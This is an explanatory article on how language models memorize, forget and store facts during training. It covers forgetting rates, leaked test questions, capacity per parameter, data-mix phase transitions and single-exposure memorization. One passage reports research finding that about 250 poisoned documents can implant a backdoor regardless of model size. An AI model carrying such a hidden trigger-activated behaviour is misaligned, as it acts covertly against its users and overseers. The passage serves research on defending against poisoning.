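Identical copies of a passage raise the log probability of test sentences more than paraphrases do, even when the test sentences use new wording, but the gain usually fades faster. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the decay constants for copies and paraphrases were 0.25 and 0.21 for sentences from the passage, 0.25 and 0.23 for paraphrased sentences, and 0.20 and 0.15 for statements that combined several sentences. About 1,000 steps after the last exposure, copies and paraphrases had similar gains.

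A plausible explanation is that copies mostly strengthen one string of words, while paraphrases share only the fact, so training on them strengthens the fact itself. Chang and colleagues did not test this, but they do argue that copies push a model towards reciting and away from generalizing, which may be one reason why removing duplicates from a corpus improves models. The difference did not hold in the 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage, where paraphrases faded slightly faster than copies. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) found a similar trade-off. The concepts a model learned most strongly were also those it forgot most strongly, though the concepts that gained more also had more to lose.

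The wording of the text that comes in between may matter more. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model one invented fact and then ten more, one after another. They taught each fact either by repeating a single statement or with 24 varied examples. The method they used for the first fact made no clear difference to whether the model could still answer questions about it at the end. The method they used for the ten later facts made a large one:

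| First fact | Accuracy on the first fact if later facts were repeated statements | Accuracy on the first fact if later facts were varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

These figures are weak evidence of how fast models forget facts in ordinary training, which mixes millions of topics in every batch. But they do show that the amount of intervening text doesn't by itself determine how much a model forgets.

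Batch size also affects how long a gain lasts. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the point at which the gain from identical copies was projected to reach zero fell from 105 billion tokens to about 2.8 billion. In training steps, the drop was smaller, from about 25,000 to 11,000, because a run with small batches makes 16 times as many updates per token. Much of the advantage of large batches may therefore come from making fewer updates between exposures. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trained a search model to generate web page identifiers, similarly found that forgetting followed the sum of the learning rates over all updates since the exposure. Larger batches gave a larger initial gain, but it faded at the same rate.

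A larger model gains more from each exposure. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo had larger immediate gains than the 1-billion-parameter one, and its zero point, where the gain has completely faded, came after 105 billion tokens rather than 40 billion. More training didn't increase the immediate gains, which were similar for checkpoints trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that large and diverse corpora help because more facts recur often enough to accumulate.

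Their last checkpoint did forget copies more slowly, but only because developers lower the learning rate as training proceeds. When the researchers trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, this advantage disappeared. Banaei and colleagues show how such a schedule can hide forgetting. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates raised the average log probability per token by 0.084 at the peak, but only 21% of that gain remained at the end of training. Documents inserted after update 20,000 raised it by only 0.022, but 82% of that gain remained, so both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018. Someone who examined only the finished model would see the same gain for early and late documents, and might conclude that the model had forgotten nothing.

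### Leaked test questions

Forgetting also affects how far we can trust test scores, because leaked test questions raise a model's score only if the model still retains them when training ends. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 124 million parameters and inserted test questions up to 144 times each during one stretch of 2.5 billion tokens. Right afterwards, the model did much better on these questions than on others. After another 12.5 billion tokens of text without the test questions, this advantage was gone, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

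They then tried OLMo-7B. Four exposures to each question raised its accuracy on four tests by an average of 17 percentage points. Another 25,000 steps of training removed 87% of that increase. No significant effect remained on two of the tests, and the model kept an advantage of about 2 points on the other two. Chang and colleagues' line for a model of the same size reaches zero at about this point, although accuracy and log probability need not fall together.

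Complete forgetting seems to require new text. When Bordt and colleagues kept training a model on the same 100 million tokens, the effect of the leaked questions levelled off above zero.

Weight decay causes some of the forgetting. This standard setting shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which multiplies the contribution of earlier updates by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, an update keeps 47% of its original size after 25,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. The models forgot faster than this, and they forgot even without weight decay, so later updates must also interfere with earlier ones.

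Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. They used the published training settings and assumed a weight decay for Llama. This forgetting would hardly matter for Dante's birthplace, which comes up throughout training, but a rare fact mentioned only early on could disappear. The estimates are uncertain because early data can still influence the finished model by changing the course of later training. The experiments also used only test questions, and Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget unique strings, such as personal details, at a different rate.

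### When recall falls but the loss improves

Developers usually judge training by the loss, which is the average cross-entropy of the model's predictions. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) show that the loss can be a poor guide to factual recall. They further trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, already tuned to follow instructions, on the Wikipedia pages of 100 people and places. After each of 100 passes over the pages, they asked the model ten questions about each person or place. They scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words it contained.

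The score peaked at 37–38% between the third and fifth passes, then dropped to 20–23% and stayed there. The loss fell quickly and then levelled off, with no sign of the drop in score. The model had scored about 30% before this training, so it was worse at answering questions about the pages after 100 passes than before the first.

The loss can improve in this way because it averages over every token on a page, few of which state the fact being asked about. A model can lower the loss by learning the pages' exact wording while its answers get worse. The model may also have lost some of its general ability to answer questions. Its accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to under 30% within ten passes, which is close to chance. The collapse in recall therefore doesn't show that the facts had left the parameters. O'Neill and colleagues found direct evidence that a model can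 fail to recall a fact and still retain part of the original increase in the log probability of a sentence stating it. In 54 cases, a model that had learned later facts as repeated statements failed every question about an earlier one, but in the median case it retained 69% of that increase.

Repeated passes over a few pages are also an unusual way to train. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six models on web pages collected after the models' original data ended. Five of the six also got better at questions about earlier events. The researchers attribute this mainly to old pages in the new data, which exposed the models again to facts they might otherwise have lost. Of the web addresses in the new data, 60–70% had appeared in earlier collections.

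Even so, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went from right to wrong on 9.3% of true-or-false questions about earlier events, while going from wrong to right on 26.0%. Some of these changes are probably lucky or unlucky guesses, but they also show how an improving average can hide the loss of particular facts.

### When the exposures come

A model may retain nothing from an exposure very early in training, because it can't yet store facts efficiently. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common, then stopped improving for a while before they began to learn who was born where. During the pause, they developed the attention patterns that connect a person's name with the place in the text where a fact about that person comes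 next. When the researchers gave a new model attention patterns from one that was past this stage, the pause disappeared. They conclude that a model doesn't retain facts from data it sees before the pause ends.

The pause grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the training data, and was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Training first on a small group and then on everyone let the models store more facts in the same number of steps, because the small group's biographies helped build the attention patterns that the models later used for everyone else.

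When Zucchet and colleagues took a model already trained on biographies and trained it further only on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. These models had only about 44 million parameters and saw only biographies, so the timing may be quite different in a large model.

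Spreading repeated exposures to a fact across training can work better than concentrating them at the end, even though late exposures have less time to fade. Bordt and colleagues compared questions that appeared mostly early, mostly late, or evenly throughout training. Models remembered the early ones least and the evenly spaced ones best. Wei and colleagues also inserted texts at different stages of training and found that models can forget sensitive text that doesn't appear again. They recommend putting such text early in training.

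Early exposures can help when later ones follow. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained small models on the same total amount of text about music. Some were trained on all of it in a separate stage after general training, while others were trained on part of it earlier, mixed with general text. The first group predicted music text best immediately after the separate stage, but the second group predicted it better after further training on chemistry.

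Developers can also choose when to repeat training examples. The method in *When to Review* (2026) borrows a schedule from flashcard software and returns to the examples the model is currently retaining poorly. Models trained this way recovered old knowledge that they lost when trained only on new text. The spacing and timing of mentions therefore matter as well as their number. A model may keep a fact from ten mentions spread across training and lose another whose ten mentions all came near the start.

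## Why can many exposures teach one model a fact and another nothing?

A model can be trained on a fact hundreds of times at short intervals and still not learn it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained three models with 70 million parameters each on the same 320,000 invented biographies. Each biography appeared about 400 times in every run, and the runs differed only in how much web text was mixed in. The model whose training text was 80% biographies correctly completed 87% of the test sentences about these people. The model trained on 40% biographies completed 40% correctly, and the one trained on 20% completed 0.5%, about what guessing would achieve.

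The number of exposures was the same in all three runs, so it can't explain the difference. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's capacity (the amount of information its parameters can hold) and to the other content in the corpus that could take up that capacity.

### How much a model can hold

To measure capacity, researchers need facts whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender. A city drawn from 200 equally likely ones carries log<sub>2</sub> 200 = 7.6 bits, so about eight yes-or-no questions would identify it. Together, the attributes carry 47.6 bits per person.

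They then calculated how many bits a trained model holds for each of its parameters:

capacity ratio = [N log<sub>2</sub>(N<sub>0</sub>/e<sup>p₁</sup>) + N log<sub>2</sub>(S<sub>0</sub>/e<sup>p₂</sup>)] / P.

Here N is the number of people, P the number of parameters, N<sub>0</sub> the number of possible names (160 million) and S<sub>0</sub> the number of possible combinations of attributes (about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>). The model's cross-entropy is p₁ on the names and p₂ on the attributes. If the model predicts the attributes no better than chance, p₂ equals ln S<sub>0</sub> and the second term is zero. If it predicts them perfectly, p₂ is zero and the second term is 47.6 bits per person. For a million people, perfect prediction of both names and attributes comes to about 55 million bits.

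Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, using a modified version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models held about 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best held about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training on questions about half of the people in the data, the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half.

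The figure of 2 bits per parameter held for several model designs and after rounding each parameter to 8 bits once training was done, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. Other methods give somewhat different results. Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. But they measured capacity under unusually favourable conditions, with a corpus that contained only biographies and repeated every fact equally often.

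The researchers also trained a model on a corpus in which only one-eighth of the text described the people they tested. The rest described people drawn at random from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared, and the model could learn almost nothing about the people in this pool. After 100 exposures to the tested biographies, it had learned only a twentieth as much about the tested people as a model trained on their biographies alone. After 1,000 exposures, the shortfall had fallen to a factor of 1.3. When the additional text instead repeated facts about 1,000 people, it did no harm. Adding a special token to the start of each tested biography, much like a web address at the top of a page, reduced the shortfall after 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

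### Biographies mixed with web text

Gu and colleagues mixed similar biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a collection of over a trillion tokens of educational web pages. Each biography stated five facts, and each time it appeared, its sentences were in a new order and used newly chosen templates. To test a model, they gave it an opening such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and checked whether its most probable continuation exactly matched the correct answer.

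The first experiment held the share of biographies in the training data constant and varied model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The smallest models' accuracy stayed near zero, but above a certain size, accuracy rose abruptly to more than 60%. When biographies made up a larger share of the data, smaller models could learn them.

Gu and colleagues found the same abrupt rise when they kept model size constant and varied the share of biographies in the training mix. With 70 million parameters, average accuracy over three runs was 0.4% when biographies made up 20% of the mix, 0.8% at 25%, 7% at 30% and 58% at 45%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% at 40%. They call these jumps phase transitions, after sudden changes such as water freezing. They found similar jumps in models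 with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on fewer biographies and for less time.

Both of the smaller models had enough capacity to store the facts. The five facts about each person contain about 46 bits of information, so the 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 70 million parameters can store 140 million bits, over nine times as much.

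Longer training did not make up for a low share of biographies in two tests by Gu and colleagues. They trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long with a 20% share, exposing it to each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy stayed near zero. They also trained the 410-million-parameter model four times as long with a 20% share. It learned nothing from about 200 exposures to each biography, although about 100 had been enough for 80% accuracy when the share was 40%.

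The models in these runs might still learn the biographies with more training, but the time required grows very fast as the share falls. Above a share of 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy. Below 40%, the training needed rose much more steeply. At 25%, the small model needed more than twice as many steps as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares.

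If the researchers delete some of the biographies, each remaining one can also appear more often while biographies' share of the training data stays the same. The table shows the results for the 410-million-parameter model, with approximate intervals calculated from the number of passes that Gu and colleagues report.

| Biographies in the mix | Share of training text | Tokens between appearances of one biography | Accuracy |
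|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 40% | 320 million | 80% |
| 720,000 | 20% | 360 million | 40% |
| 800,000 | 20% | 400 million | 1% |
| 1,280,000 | 30% | 430 million | 0.5% |
| 1,280,000 | 20% | 640 million | 0.4% |

The model learned the biographies when each appeared at least once every 360 million tokens, and learned almost nothing when the interval was 400 million or more. It didn't matter whether the researchers reached that frequency by raising the biographies' share of the training data or by removing people. The model knew practically none of the biographies when there were 800,000, but a large part of them when there were 720,000, though it saw each one only about 11% more often. Counting the documents about Gracie Tessa Howell is therefore not enough to tell whether the model learned about her, because that may also depend on how many other people the corpus describes.

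Gu and colleagues got a similar result when they continued training a partly trained model on real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. Deleting half of the people from the data quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. When they instead kept everyone and added enough short lines listing only a name, birth date and occupation, the model learned 20 times as many facts. These lines state a fact in far fewer tokens than a biography does. *Cram Less to Fit More* also recommends removing facts from the training data when the facts together carry more information than the model can hold. In those cases, models learn even less than their capacity allows, especially when some facts are much more frequent than others.

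### Training as a knapsack problem

The knapsack problem is to fill a bag of limited size with items of the greatest total value. Gu and colleagues treat a fully trained model as the solution to a similar problem. They assume that training finds the model with the lowest average loss over the whole data mix, among all the models that its capacity allows. Under this assumption, capacity goes wherever one more bit of it lowers the average loss the most.

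When facts are equally frequent, each bit of capacity used to store them reduces training loss by the same amount until the model has stored them all. In web text, learning the most common patterns reduces loss a lot, and each further refinement reduces it less. A small model can fill its whole capacity with web-text patterns that reduce loss more per bit than storing biographies would.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has ten units of capacity and that two units would hold every biography. Each of those two units lowers the loss on biographies by 3 points. On web text, the nth unit lowers the loss by 100/n² points, so the first lowers it by 100, the ninth by 1.23 and the tenth by 1. A unit's effect on the average loss is the reduction it gives on one type of text, multiplied by that type's share of the training mix.

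| Share of biographies | Gain from one unit spent on biographies | Gain from the ninth and tenth units spent on web text | Best use of the ten units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 3 = 0.60 | 0.8 × 1.23 = 0.99 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | Ten on web text |
| 30% | 0.3 × 3 = 0.90 | 0.7 × 1.23 = 0.86 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | Eight on web text, two on biographies |

The best model knows none of the biographies when their share of the training data is 20% and all of them when it is 30%, although its capacity is five times what they need in both cases. A larger model would learn them even at 20%. With 13 units, for example, the twelfth and thirteenth would each gain 0.60 on biographies, but only 0.56 and 0.47 on web text.

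The calculation doesn't depend on how long the model trains, because longer training adds exposures to both the biographies and the web text and leaves each fact's contribution to the average loss unchanged. This is consistent with the result for the model that learned nothing from 3,000 exposures.

This account may also explain why the random people in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment did less lasting harm than web text. Storing a fact about someone who never comes up again doesn't lower the loss, so with enough training the model should devote its capacity to the biographies that recur. But web text has an almost endless supply of patterns that do lower the loss.

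Forgetting between exposures could also produce a threshold, and Gu and colleagues' results don't rule it out as part of the cause. But when they varied the batch size by a factor of four while keeping the share of biographies constant, accuracy changed little and was slightly higher with small batches. Larger batches mean fewer updates between appearances of a biography, so they should raise accuracy if those updates were erasing what the model had learned from it.

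The account's weakest point is its assumption that training finds the best possible allocation. Gradient descent only takes small steps that lower the loss, and it might stop well short of the best one. The assumption does lead to predictions, though, and later theoretical work has used the same idea. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites it in an analysis of hallucination. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes a similar limit, in which a model's room for random facts can't exceed its total capacity minus what it uses for the general structure of its data.

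### How the threshold depends on the size of the model

Developers have found that the loss on web text falls with model size along a curve of the form C + A/M<sup>α</sup>, where M is the model's capacity and A, C and α are constants. The gain from one more bit is the slope of this curve, αA/M<sup>α+1</sup>. A fact is worth storing only if it is frequent enough to beat that gain, so the threshold frequency follows a power law:

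f<sub>threshold</sub> ∝ 1/M<sup>α+1</sup>.

Because the exponent is greater than 1, the threshold should fall faster than the model grows. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies that made up 1% of the mix. They divided the people into 100 groups, from very frequent to very rare, and found the group at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80%. The threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. Their earlier estimate of α from the loss on web text, 0.283, predicts an exponent of 1.283. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts that are roughly 14 times as rare by the measured exponent, or 19 times by the predicted one.

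The agreement is good, but the exponent is not settled. A model with 410 million parameters is nearly six times the size of one with 70 million, so the measured law predicts a threshold almost eight times lower. In the experiments with a varying share of biographies, it was only about three times lower. One possible reason is that the theory assumes a fully trained model, but the larger model had been trained on each biography fewer times.

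Gu and colleagues also looked for the pattern in released models, including the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They used 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, a database of facts, and estimated how often the training data mentions each fact from the monthly views of the matching Wikipedia pages. Larger models generally reached 60% accuracy on less popular subjects than smaller models did, and within a family, the popularity needed fell with model size roughly as a power law. The fit is loose. When the researchers used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not disclosed, the 95% confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

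Thresholds also appear when models learn a simple procedure. Gu and colleagues took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of the line between two points. They then trained models from scratch on a mix of this collection and web text. Accuracy again stayed low until the collection's share of the training data or the size of the model passed a certain point, then rose quickly.

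The models did more than repeat training examples. A typical run with a 40% share included fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems, yet the model solved 60% of new problems drawn at random. In a second test, a model with 70 million parameters learned to find the largest of 30 numbers with 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 of the 10<sup>60</sup> possible lists.

### The same number of copies in a larger corpus

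Gu and colleagues' biographies made up a far larger share of the training mix than any such source does in practice. They note that Wikipedia, for example, accounts for less than 0.1% of the tokens in OLMo 2's corpus. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of dilution at more realistic proportions with their Hubble models, released in October 2025.

For each of their two model sizes, they trained one pair of models on 100 billion tokens and another on 500 billion, and only one model in each pair received the inserted texts. The inserted texts cover three kinds of risk:

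- For copyright, they include passages from popular and little-known books, passages from recent Wikipedia articles, and sentences that exist in two wordings, of which the corpus received one.
- For privacy, they include artificial biographies, cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and chats under random usernames.
- For the testing of models, they include questions from standard and newly published tests.

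The copies total about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. Wei and colleagues first removed 7,540 documents that matched an inserted text, so that the corpus would contain only the copies they inserted. They also trained three models that each received only one of the three groups of texts. Each model gave the same results for its group as the model that received all three, so the groups did not noticeably affect one another.

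Both corpora received the same texts the same number of times, which made each text five times rarer in the larger one. As the number of copies increased, memorization rose more slowly on nearly every test in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, so a model is more likely to memorize a password that appears once in a small corpus than one that appears once in a large corpus. They therefore recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data.

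Enough copies of a passage can overcome dilution. Wei and colleagues also inserted passages from little-known books into the larger corpus and tested whether the loss of the larger model, which was trained on that corpus, could distinguish them from similar passages they had left out. Given one passage of each kind, guessing that the one with the lower loss was in the corpus would be right 56% of the time for passages with 4 copies, 73% with 16 and 99.6% with 64.

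The experiment clearly shows that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus. It is weaker evidence that only the ratio of copies to corpus size matters, because it used just two corpus sizes. If only the ratio mattered, a model should remember a text equally well after seeing five times as many copies in a corpus five times as large. Hubble also can't distinguish the knapsack account from ordinary forgetting, because a larger corpus puts more training between copies.

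### When a fixed number of documents is enough

Another study from October 2025, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others, seems to contradict the Hubble result. Davies and Gal (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, in both a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion. The larger model trained on over 20 times as much text, so the documents made up a far smaller fraction of its corpus.

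Part of the explanation may be that the larger model had a larger corpus. Larger models are better at learning rare material, which could offset the dilution. Gu and colleagues' power law suggests that the two effects should nearly cancel. A model with 13 billion parameters is about 22 times the size of one with 600 million, so its threshold frequency should be about 35 times lower. If its corpus is also 22 times as large, it needs about 0.6 times as many relevant documents (22/35) as the smaller model. That is a small change for a 22-fold difference in size. Wei and colleagues compared models of the same size, so no difference in size could offset the dilution.

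This calculation applies a law about biographies to a very different kind of learning. It can't be the whole explanation if the number also stays constant when only the corpus grows, and Davies and Gal describe the result as holding regardless of model size or the amount of training data.

The content of the documents probably matters too. All 250 teach the same behaviour, which may take very little capacity, whereas Wei and colleagues' models had to retain thousands of different passages and personal details. Anthropic limits its finding to simple backdoors that set off low-stakes behaviours. If the input that sets off a backdoor hardly occurs in ordinary text, later training is also unlikely to change the model's response to it. By contrast, the model has to distinguish a person's birth city from those of everyone else in the corpus.

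The two studies also measure success differently. A backdoor counts as implanted once it works reliably, so its success rate may not show whether dilution has weakened it slightly. Wei and colleagues measured small changes in the probability of a text, which can reveal weakening long before a model fails completely.

### One corpus and models of different sizes

Models of different sizes can learn different things from the same corpus. When Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same 500 billion tokens, the larger one memorized more on every test for the same number of copies. It also needed fewer copies before memorization became measurable.

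A similar difference appears in models trained on ordinary text, with nothing inserted. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed four models as they learned to answer questions that compare two entities. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never learned the right procedure and kept relying on a shortcut based on position. The 13-billion-parameter model switched to the right procedure after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model switched after about 400 billion tokens.

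This matters for developers who test a new data source on a small model before using it to train a large one. Gu and colleagues warn that the small model may show no benefit from a source that would teach the large one a great deal. A developer who saw only how their 70-million-parameter models did when biographies made up 20% of the training data might reasonably have discarded the biographies.

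## Can a model retain something it saw only once?

A single exposure leaves a measurable trace in a language model, but the trace usually fades and is rarely enough for the model to recite a passage it couldn't already mostly predict. Some researchers describe texts that models saw once and retained until the end of training, while others call such cases an illusion. These researchers often use different tests of memory, and a model may have been trained many times on a text that a researcher counts as appearing once.

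### One document can contain many copies

The best-known early evidence comes from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, picked 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 of them contained text from its training data. Some contained strings of random characters that came from a single document. Nobody could guess such a string, so the model must have memorized it.

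But a single document can repeat a string many times. In the nine cases that Carlini and colleagues list, the document contained the string between 10 and 311 times. Removing duplicate documents from a corpus does not remove this repetition.

The researchers estimated how many times text must be repeated for GPT-2 to memorize it by using a web page in the corpus that listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them dozens of times. They gave GPT-2 the beginning of a link and sampled 10,000 continuations. Of the 13 links they report, the largest version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced all ten that appeared at least 33 times and none of the three that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version produced none in this test. It produced the most frequent link, which appeared 359 times, only after the researchers gave it six more characters and used a more thorough search.

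Copies on one page also differ from exposures spread across training. If several copies fall within the same training passage, the model processes them all in one update and can predict the later ones from the first.

### Recognizing a text and reciting it

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, controlled how many times the models saw each sentence. He fine-tuned 19 models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. To test recognition, he paired each studied sentence with a new one and counted the model as right if its loss was lower on the studied sentence. To test recall, he gave the model the first half of a sentence and compared its continuation with the second half.

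| Exposures | Recognizing studied text | Completing ordinary sentences | Completing random words or characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very high accuracy in almost all models | Far from perfect | Far from perfect |
| 2 | Near perfect | Very good in the best models | Near chance |
| 3 | Near perfect | Near perfect in most models | Good in the best models |

The models still recognized the studied sentence very accurately when the new one differed by a single word, such as "duty" in place of "obligation". After one exposure to strings of random words, they even preferred those strings to ordinary sentences they hadn't seen.

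A recognition test needs only a difference in loss, but to recite a passage a model must produce the right word at every step. Wei and colleagues found the same gap in their Hubble models. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage in the smaller corpus were enough to detect from the 8-billion-parameter model's loss that it had trained on the passage. A difference in the model's ability to recite such passages appeared only at 16 copies.

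Orhan's exposures were also unusually strong. He chose the learning rate and batch size that gave the best memory, and trained the models only on the study sentences. In ordinary training, each update is based on hundreds or thousands of texts.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested a single exposure under more realistic conditions. They used checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models with a published training corpus. They inserted a new 256-token passage into one batch, then trained the model on ordinary text for the remainder of a 200-step run. Every ten steps, they prompted the model with pieces of the passage and recorded its longest correct continuation.

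With batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced an average of about 12 tokens at its peak, 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of the passages, it reproduced about five. Larger batches shortened the reproduced stretches. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, so Huang and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a model of this size or smaller would memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

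Even 12 tokens is probably an overestimate. For this test the researchers restarted the optimizer, the part of the training procedure that uses a record of earlier updates to scale each new one. They note that a restart gives the first few batches too much influence, and the passage was in the first batch. But they counted only exact words, so the test would miss a smaller rise in the passage's probability.

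### Texts that only seem to appear once

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, make the strongest case that models can retain a text from one exposure. They followed texts from early in the training of two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. To exclude simple patterns, they kept only texts that compression software could shrink by less than a fifth. They counted a text as seen once if their search found no other training example that shared a 30-token stretch with it.

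The researchers gave each model 32 tokens of each text and counted the edits needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the text's actual continuation. The models never memorized the vast majority of the texts. For the rest, the number of edits rose and fell between checkpoints without any overall trend. Some texts needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although by the researchers' count they had not appeared in training again.

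Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization, because they think the parameters held the text all along. They tested this by adding small random numbers to every parameter of the earlier checkpoint. They did this 200 times and kept the best result for each text. This recovered texts that resurfaced later in training, which repeated sampling from the unaltered model did not. It did not recover texts that the model had never memorized or had not yet been trained on.

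The experiment is good evidence that a model can hold more of a text than it produces at a given checkpoint. It is much weaker evidence that the model learned the text from one exposure, because the published examples look like boilerplate. One is a chat bot's automatic reply, in Spanish, directing people to a Spanish-language help channel, and another is a website's disclaimer. The preprint, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (2024), adds the standard licence notice from an open-access journal article.

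The model's mistakes also suggest that it had seen other versions of the text. At step 19,000, its version of the bot's reply included a command for joining the channel, which does not appear in the text it was supposed to have memorized. The most likely source is a different version of the same reply elsewhere in the corpus. A search for 30 matching tokens can miss such near-duplicates, because a name or date that changes every 20 tokens breaks every match. A search that covers only part of training also misses copies that appeared before that part.

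Huang and colleagues found the same problem when they examined rare texts that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia could recite. Of the memorized sequences in their sample, 94% appeared at least once in every 5 million training examples. They read the other 6% and found four reasons the model seemed to have memorized them from one exposure.

| Explanation | Share of the rare texts | How the model can produce the text |
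|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | It completes a standard text whose variable parts, such as a name, are usually in the prompt |
| Variant | 21% | It has seen the text with different spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Inductive pattern | 17% | It continues a pattern, such as a numbered list or a repeated phrase |
| Composition | 8% | It combines common patterns by a rule that the prompt makes clear |

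The percentages could come from as few as 24 texts (13, 5, 4 and 2), so they only roughly indicate how common each explanation is. Exact matching had missed near-duplicates of some texts, as it did in Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment. The model could already produce others at a checkpoint saved before they first appeared, so the exposure had taught it nothing that the test could measure. Testing earlier checkpoints on Duan and colleagues' examples would show how much their models learned from the single exposure.

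Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divide the texts that Pythia can reproduce into three groups:

- Recited texts have at least six copies in the corpus.
- Reconstructed texts follow a repeating or counting pattern, so a model can continue them without having memorized them.
- Recollected texts are the remainder, which have at most five copies and follow neither pattern.

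Recollected texts made up 4.49% of what the 70-million-parameter model had memorized and 11.34% of what the 12-billion-parameter model had, and the larger model had also memorized more text in total. Larger models therefore reproduce rare text more often. But a model may have seen a recollected text more than once, and the group probably includes many of Huang and colleagues' templates, because the only patterns its rules exclude are repetition and counting.

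Many of the recollected texts are legal or religious, and such texts often exist in several versions. Prashanth and colleagues therefore checked whether uncounted near-duplicates explained the memorization. They found that rare texts with more close matches in the corpus were no more likely to be memorized, and sometimes less likely. This counts against the idea that the model was reciting a common text that the search had failed to count. They suggest instead that the model memorizes the slight differences between versions, such as two translations of the same scripture. If so, a rare translation of a familiar verse might contain only a few words that the model has to learn. That is much easier than memorizing a new passage, and judging by Huang and colleagues' 12 tokens, a few exposures could be enough.

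### Whether the trace lasts

A counterfactual training run avoids having to count near-duplicates, because both models train on the same ones. In *Learned, Then Lost* (August 2026), Speck and Shepard trained 32 small GPT-2-type models. Each had 124 million parameters and trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They trained four models from each of eight random starting points. The four were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when the researchers replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch for three of them.

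The replacement contained a 194-token passage about a real person named Jimmie Nicol, a similar passage about an invented person named Gizmo Harrington, or random characters. The fourth model trained on the original batch. To measure what a model had learned about Harrington, Speck and Shepard compared it with the model that had received the Nicol passage, so that any general effect of changing the batch would cancel out. They tested the Nicol passage in the same way.

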